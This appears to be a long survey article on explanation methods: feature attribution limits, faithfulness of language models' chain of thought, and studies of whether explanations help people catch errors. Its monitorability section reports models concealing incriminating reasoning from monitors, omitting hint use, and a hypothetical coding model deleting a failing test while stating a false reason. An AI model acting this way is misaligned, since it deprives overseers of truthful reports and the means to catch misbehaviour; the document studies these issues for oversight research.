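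The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work for most models that people train. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* also examines average performance. One calculation uses the models f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compares the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution has the wrong sign for about 30% of models. The paper's proposition puts the error rate above 25% without requiring the baseline to average 0, but it needs some condition of that kind, because with a baseline fixed at 0.9 the sign would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

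The experiments, which are closer to practice, used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each input tested, the researchers changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then used attributions to predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

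The image results are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because each feature was a single pixel. A hospital marker covers many pixels, and a heatmap can highlight all of them, as DeGrave and colleagues found.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* recommends deciding what question needs an answer, then running the model on inputs that answer it, as in the exchange of letters between X-rays. To test whether a watermark matters, an auditor can change its brightness at random and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of brightness, and the auditor wants to catch any effect of 0.01 or more within a brightness range of 0.05. If the output has moved by 0.01 at some brightness, it must also have moved a little at every brightness less than 0.01 away. Those values make up at least a fifth of the range, so ten random queries would miss the effect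 at most 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, and twenty at most about 1%. The test never raises a false alarm for a model that ignores the watermark.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels, the paper estimates that detecting such an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries, and it could take far more if the effect is confined to a corner of the range. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how fast the output changes, which developers of neural networks often can't provide. But additive, linear attributions fail even when the reader knows this limit, so the improvement comes from running the model.

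### Short answers to chosen questions

None of these theorems rules out a short, true answer to one question. For the X-ray classifier, one might be: "We blanked out the lungs in 1,000 scans, and no prediction changed." A radiologist can learn from this that the classifier isn't using the lungs. The answer isn't completely faithful, because nobody could calculate the classifier's outputs from it. It also doesn't mention the marker.

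The sentence can support a guarantee even if the model is complex. If the 1,000 scans are a random sample from the hospital group, we can be 95% confident that blanking out the lungs would change the prediction for fewer than 0.3% of the group's scans. The limit comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p. This guarantee is possible because it concerns a share of the scans from one source, whereas the impossibility results are about succeeding on every input or for every model. It allows for a few exceptions and doesn't extend to hospitals outside the group, where the scans may be different.

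Partial faithfulness is therefore easier to judge if the explanation states what question it answers, which inputs it covers and how often the answer is wrong. "The model relies on income" leaves out all three. An auditor with access to the model can check a claim that includes them, such as "Among last year's refused applicants, raising income by $5,000 would have reversed 40% of the decisions."

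A true but partial answer can mislead by what it leaves out. A lender could accurately report the effect of income without mentioning that zip code has a larger effect. More precision about income wouldn't help an applicant discover this. An auditor who chooses her own questions could discover it, but only if she thinks to ask about zip code.

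## Are a language model's own written explanations faithful, stable and useful?

A written explanation could mention zip code even if nobody asked about it. It can also describe how two features act together, as in "The debt is too high for this income", whereas an attribution gives each feature a separate score. A written explanation can also use concepts the reader already knows, such as a patient's mental state, even if no single word or pixel corresponds to them.

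Training makes a language model's explanations plausible by default, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the reasons it gives affected the output. A chain of thought can influence the answer but doesn't always, because the model may work out the answer directly from the question and make little use of the reasoning in between. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates explanatory faithfulness (whether the text correctly describes how the model reached its answer) from causal faithfulness (whether the model used the text to reach it). A justification written after the answer can correctly describe how the model reached it, and a chain of thought that the model relied on can still leave out an important influence.

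### How researchers test written explanations

The main tests change something and run the model again. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes six steps, calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm and answers 30 cm.

- A hint test adds a suggestion to the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model now answers 32 cm. A faithful explanation would mention the line.
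- A step test alters the reasoning and asks the model to answer again from the altered version. If the tester changes the hypotenuse to 14 cm, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 31 cm.
- A counterfactual test changes a fact in the question, then checks whether the explanation cited the facts that turn out to matter.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, describe a counterfactual test of GPT-3.5. They asked it which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and described the skills and character of each. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else, and it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Averaged over both versions, it chose the woman 72% of the time and the younger candidate 52%. Its explanations cited age, traits and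 skills but never gender.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical factor, and they must be sound reasoning. The last condition doesn't belong if the aim is to describe the model, because a faithful account of a model that adds two numbers wrongly has to include the wrong addition. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness isn't strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

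### Influences that the text leaves out

The best-known hint tests found that models usually didn't mention the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where a hint had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

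The five hints that added text were influential in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard of judging.

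Some of the apparent omissions may be chance. When a model's answer is uncertain, any change to the prompt may switch it. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and the models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If chance switches were that common for every hint, they would account for 186 of the 650 cases in which the hint was a supposed earlier answer. That hint had the lowest acknowledgement rate of the five, at 35.5%, but the rate could then be as high as 50% among the cases where the hint changed the answer.

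Hint tests also stop working when models ignore the hints. Mayne and colleagues report that this has happened with recent frontier models, and that Anthropic retired its version of the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open models Young tested still switched answers in 20% to 45% of runs, so the test remains informative for them.

Matton and colleagues use a counterfactual test, which doesn't need a misleading hint. They change one concept in a question at a time and measure how much the distribution of answers changes. They also record how often the explanations cite that concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their real effects.

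One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to choose which of them is generally incompetent or answer that it can't tell. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
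| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation in the table is −0.50, but the published score is −0.34 because Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pulls each question's score towards the dataset average.

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question mentions social identity. GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than GPT-4o on these questions (0.75 against 0.56), but its explanations more often left out a social bias. The average score therefore doesn't measure how harmful a model's omissions are.

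The pattern also appeared in medical questions. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state, which had the largest effect on its answers, but always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. The study used only 30 questions per dataset and models from 2024, and its social questions came from a set designed to elicit unfaithful explanations. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how often current models omit such influences in ordinary use.

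Despite such findings, many researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimate that the central claims of 217 depend on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Does an unneeded step make an explanation unfaithful?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a step test to 16 frontier models. They measured necessity and sufficiency for single sentences of the reasoning: how often the answer changed without a sentence, and how often it stayed the same with that sentence alone. Their overall score is

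necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so reasoning scores highly if every sentence matters and none is enough alone.

For most of the general-purpose models, removing a sentence of the written reasoning almost never changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to produce the same answer 98.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was 86% to 96% accurate on six kinds of task, but removing a sentence changed its answer at most 15% of the time on any of them.

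However, low necessity may show only redundancy, as in the two-feature "or" model. If a chain of thought states the decisive reason three times, deleting any one of those sentences may not change the answer. In the triangle problem, deleting the step that calculates 5² + 12² = 169 still leaves √169 = 13 in the next step. Changing 13 to 14 everywhere would better test whether the model relies on the written hypotenuse.

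A step can also be redundant because it repeats information in the question. Basu and Chakraborty describe a medical case in which one of 11 steps notes a raised count of a type of white blood cell. Deleting that step would almost never change Claude's diagnosis, but the model can still read the count in the question. To find out whether the count affected the diagnosis, the tester has to remove it from the question.

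One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments supports this reading. They wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude's necessity rose from 3% with a single cue to 35% with conflicting cues, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. The models were the same in both conditions, but sentences about conflicting cues are less likely to repeat one another.

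Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning gives stronger evidence that it doesn't need that reasoning. On the original film reviews, Claude was 5 percentage points less accurate with a chain of thought than without. So its reasoning had little causal role there, but it could still accurately describe why the model chose its answer. If a review calls a film "very, very slow", the word "slow" may well be why the model classifies it as negative, even if the model doesn't need to write that down.

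Basu and Chakraborty also identify models whose steps do matter, but some of these results are hard to believe. For OpenAI's o4-mini, they report a necessity of 88.3% on the film reviews and a sufficiency of 1.6%. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the model's earlier answer about half the time. O4-mini probably often gave no readable answer after the alteration, and the test counted this as a change.

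The same problem affects the study's scaffolding category, in which reasoning greatly improves accuracy but the individual steps are interchangeable. The main example is Kimi-K2.5, which in one comparison classified only 3% of reviews correctly without reasoning. Three direct prompts all gave 0%, and the researchers concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. But scores so far below chance more likely mean that the answers were missing or in the wrong format. The study is therefore better evidence that many models write redundant steps than that models fall into its proposed categories.

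### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem of redundant steps by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model. Their experiment has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol level.
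3. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer the second case. They make one prediction from the original question and answer, and another with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers score the predictions.

They express the benefit as the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

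If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when the predictors were given the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

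This measure combines faithfulness with utility, because the reader's task is to predict what the model will do. An explanation that misreports the model's criteria tends to cause wrong predictions. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, by contrast, highlighted punctuation helped users spot errors without describing the model.

The connection isn't exact, however. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the five model families, explanations from another model provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The other model had no access to how the first one reached its answer, so most of the benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. It may come from sensible reasons that most capable models would give and that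 often happen to be the right ones. The remaining difference was small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

They subtract the accuracy without explanations because, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out, people who predict a model's behaviour may use their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. The paper also cites an experiment in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it allowed them to predict the model.

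Explanations that help on average can still mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

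The average gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. This is consistent with what Matton and colleagues found on social questions. But when the task was to predict people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more common, so concealed social bias doesn't explain most of the failures.

This experiment used language models as readers and questions with two possible answers, so it shows that explanations are useful to an automated observer of fairly simple decisions. That is not enough for an overseer who needs to catch rare failures, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

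### Stability across prompts and judges

A written explanation can change when a developer changes the prompt, even if the question stays the same. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used Matton and colleagues' score to compare several ways of asking for an explanation. On the social questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 when it reasoned before answering and 0.42 when it answered first and explained afterwards. Adding worked examples to the prompt also changed the scores, but no number of examples was best for every model.

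These differences are uncertain because each dataset had only 20 test questions. The 90% interval for the score of 0.61 runs from 0.32 to 0.91, and the interval for 0.42 runs from 0.12 to 0.71. A question-by-question comparison might still have detected a difference, but McMillan and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also didn't test whether random sampling of the output affects faithfulness. Their experiment measures how faithful the explanations are under each prompt, but it doesn't show whether their content stays the same across prompts, because two prompts could produce different explanations with equal scores.

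How faithful a model appears also depends on whether a reader checks its reasoning or its final answer. In the hint study, Young searched for keywords in both. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but they may just write short answers, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two.

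Measurements of faithfulness can differ even when the texts don't change. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 cases from the hint study to three automated classifiers. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. A pipeline that added a panel of three language models to judge the cases the keywords missed rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone rated 69.7% faithful.

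The disagreement is much larger for some hints than others:

| Hint | Rated faithful by the pipeline | Rated faithful by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

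With the professor's opinion, the pipeline and Claude agreed on 56.5% of cases. But because the pipeline rated almost everything faithful, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 883 cases only the pipeline rated the text faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

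Young traces most of the disagreement to two definitions. The keyword search in the pipeline's first stage accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then derives the same answer from invented chemistry meets the first definition but not the second.

The choice of classifier also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the pipeline and seventh with Claude. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the study can't show which classifier applies its own definition more accurately. The keyword figures aren't fully consistent. Weighted by the number of cases, the rates for the separate hints imply an overall rate of about 82%, rather than the reported 74.4%. The gap between the pipeline and Claude doesn't depend on those figures.

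### Monitorability

A chain of thought may be useful to an overseer simply because it mentions something suspicious. If it refers to an answer key that the model shouldn't have seen, she can investigate, even if the text then gives a different reason for the answer. Monitorability is the extent to which the text lets a reader detect a particular behaviour.

An explanation can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test and writes, "I'll remove this test because it is out of date." The stated reason may be false, but the reader learns about the deletion. Conversely, the explanation "I edited the files so that all the tests pass" may be true without revealing that the model deleted a test.

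OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, also supports the approach but warns that monitorability may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI has since published many of its tests so that other companies can measure monitorability in the same way and track it over time.

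The latest results suggest that the warning was justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that monitorability is lower than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the model, calls the decrease "substantial".

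OpenAI stresses that its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. But according to system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also decreased in the company's standard tests. An overseer therefore can't assume that the problem arises only when a model is told to avoid detection.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it stays more reliably within the limits set for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could account for some of the improvement. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these, it flags 1.8% of all tasks. If the next model misbehaves just as often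 but the monitor catches only 45%, it flags 0.9%. Testers could distinguish better alignment from lower monitorability by checking a sample of tasks for misbehaviour using only the model's actions. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

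## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A chain of thought may be read by another program, but in a bank or a hospital the reader of an explanation is usually a person. Experiments with people have measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- People feel helped, or say that they trust the model more.
- They agree with the model more often.
- They make better decisions on average.
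- They reject more of the model's wrong outputs.

Only rejecting a wrong output shows that a person has caught an error. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance. The number of wrong outputs people reject has to be compared with the number of right outputs they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error.

Reviewers' average accuracy can rise while their over-reliance on the model gets worse. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer decides correctly when she accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one.

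| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 71 |

The explanations add five correct decisions, yet the reviewer catches three fewer errors. They don't need to contain any information to have this effect. If they make her d percentage points more likely to accept any output, and the model is right in a share a of cases, her accuracy changes by

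ad − (1 − a)d = (2a − 1)d,

which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when written explanations accompanied an AI system's advice. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The study reports this as an increase in "appropriate reliance", because that measure combines responses to correct and wrong advice. But it cautions that the result doesn't show that explanations help people tell the two apart.

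### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026; also a chapter of Sun's thesis) tested explanations of an AI fact-checker on 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims. The system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

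One group of 69 saw only the system's verdict and its certainty. A second group of 69 also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third group of 70 saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. All three groups could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on, in the same window.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system labelled this false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation said that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and cited a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation was harder to follow because it counted a headline denying the claim as evidence against the claim, and a fragment of the same headline as evidence for it.

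| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference between the two | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

People rated both verdict explanations and uncertainty explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but neither kind significantly affected whether they accepted right or wrong verdicts. They accepted both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often with verdict explanations and slightly less often with uncertainty explanations. The experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a real difference of a few points.

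Choosing to do more research is also a loose measure of whether participants caught an error. They chose it for 27% of the correct verdicts, and may have done so simply because they wanted more information.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence documents enabled people to evaluate the system successfully, whatever explanation they saw. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what access to them contributed. Even with access, people accepted more than a third of the system's wrong verdicts.

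A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues summarise, varied whether a language model's answers listed sources. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were listed, although they clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that the sources contained correct information, so this result may not hold for a model that cites inaccurate sources.

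### Fraud analysts and the choice of measure

Online volunteers have little at stake, so experiments with professionals are more informative. Jesus and colleagues (2021) tested three fraud analysts who review transactions for a large online retailer, and reported that explanations significantly improved their accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested the same analysts again and found no improvement.

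The retailer's model gives each transaction a risk score, and analysts review the transactions with mid-range scores. They can approve or decline each one, or escalate it to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues first showed them only the transaction data, then added the score, and finally added explanations that listed six features in green or red. Each explanation came from one of three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter). Two more conditions were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address. Each condition had 500 transactions.

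Jesus and colleagues had counted every correct decision equally. The new study instead measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values it chose, this is

regret = (0.8 × legitimate sales declined + 3 × fraudulent sales approved) / (4 × all legitimate sales),

where each term is an amount in dollars. The 4 reflects an assumption that a satisfied customer will later spend three times as much again. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a declined legitimate order of the same value.

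| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
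| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

The choice of measure matters most for the score. Adding the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but barely changed regret. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so in a batch of 500, analysts who saw the score would decline about 28 fewer legitimate orders and catch less than one more fraud. Accuracy rises with each legitimate order they no longer decline, but regret depends mostly on the frauds they still miss.

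The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so the new measure doesn't explain why their benefit disappeared. Amarasinghe and colleagues also let analysts escalate cases, used more transactions, and kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. Any of these changes could account for the difference, or the earlier gain may have been due to chance.

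Changing the fraud rate can reverse a comparison of accuracy. The analysts were one percentage point more accurate with LIME than with the score alone. If half the transactions had been fraudulent, and the analysts in each condition had caught fraud and declined legitimate transactions at the same rates as before, they would have been about three points less accurate with LIME.

The analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with the real explanations than with the score alone, by about ten percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant, because each condition had only about 75 frauds. The drop was equally large when the explanations showed random features, and all the explanation conditions came after the score-only condition, so the decline may have nothing to do with what the explanations contained.

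The explanations did affect the analysts' speed and confidence. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 15 seconds per decision. The analysts said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone, so the explanations would have looked successful if judged only by how the analysts felt.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise an influential 2018 experiment in which five anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model and its explanations than with neither, but they were not tested with the model alone, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the explanations.

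### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

If faithful explanations were reliably more useful, developers could test faithfulness by computer and skip the experiments with people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) examined whether they are, using 1,150 participants and six heatmap methods. Participants saw images with a classifier's outputs, and some also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images, without heatmaps. The usefulness score was the accuracy of participants who had trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who had trained without them, so a score above 1 meant that the heatmaps helped.

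The first classifier was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The six heatmap methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34 on it, where a score above 1 means that people predicted the classifier's outputs better with heatmaps than without. In the last session, people who had trained with the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those without heatmaps. For the second classifier, which identified leaves, the scores ranged from 1.05 to 1.13. The third classifier had to distinguish two species of fox, and half of the outputs shown were wrong. No method helped people predict its outputs, and the scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

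Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness with a version of the necessity test, removing the most important pixels step by step and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Faithfulness was only weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may have been inverse. For the huskies and the leaves, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

The experiment compared only six methods, so it is weak evidence that faithfulness reduces usefulness. The faithfulness score may also be biased towards methods that use the same baseline for removed pixels. But the experiment does show that explanations with high faithfulness scores still need to be tested on people.

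Part of the reason may be that an accurate heatmap can still leave out information people need. It shows which regions of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features within them mattered. Snow is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it, but a highlighted ear doesn't show which feature of the ear separates one fox from the other. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. For the husky classifier, simpler heatmaps also tended to be more useful.

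This experiment, like the one in which language models predicted one another's answers, measured how well an observer could predict a model's outputs. Someone can learn to predict a classifier's mistakes without realising they are mistakes.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

An overseer often doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted, and the researchers warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

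Among people who were not warned, those who saw no explanations gave the shortcut classifiers a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps or either of two other kinds of explanation gave them a 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people to reject these classifiers conclusively. The lower ratings suggest that the explanations raised some doubt, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop a deployment.

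When participants were warned, only the group using TCAV rejected the shortcut classifiers, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

In separate automated tests, heatmaps often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model didn't use it, so they could also raise false alarms. They were poor at revealing a blurred background, which has no distinct outline to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But it bases this on a metric, and a person may miss information that a metric can detect.

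Clinicians missed a model's shortcut even when a heatmap highlighted it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

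| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs with signs of age, such as low bone density. The heatmaps showed what the model was relying on, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

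The heatmaps may still be useful. They reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. The clinicians were also diagnosing patients one at a time. Someone deciding whether the hospital should use the model might have paid more attention to heatmaps that kept highlighting bones.

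### Newer studies of clinicians and language models

Later studies of clinicians have mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

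Language models pose an added problem because their explanations and references are convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept that answer only 64.6% of the time.

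Physicians were much more likely to adopt the model's answer when it came with a supporting citation, whether or not the answer was correct. Those who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Those who had been right switched to a wrong answer 65% of the time with a citation and 8% without one. Citations didn't make the physicians more discerning, since the gap between their adoption of correct and wrong answers shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

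This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the supported and unsupported answers concerned different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. If supported answers are correct more often, trusting them may be sensible on average, but physicians would still risk accepting a wrong answer when it has a supporting citation.

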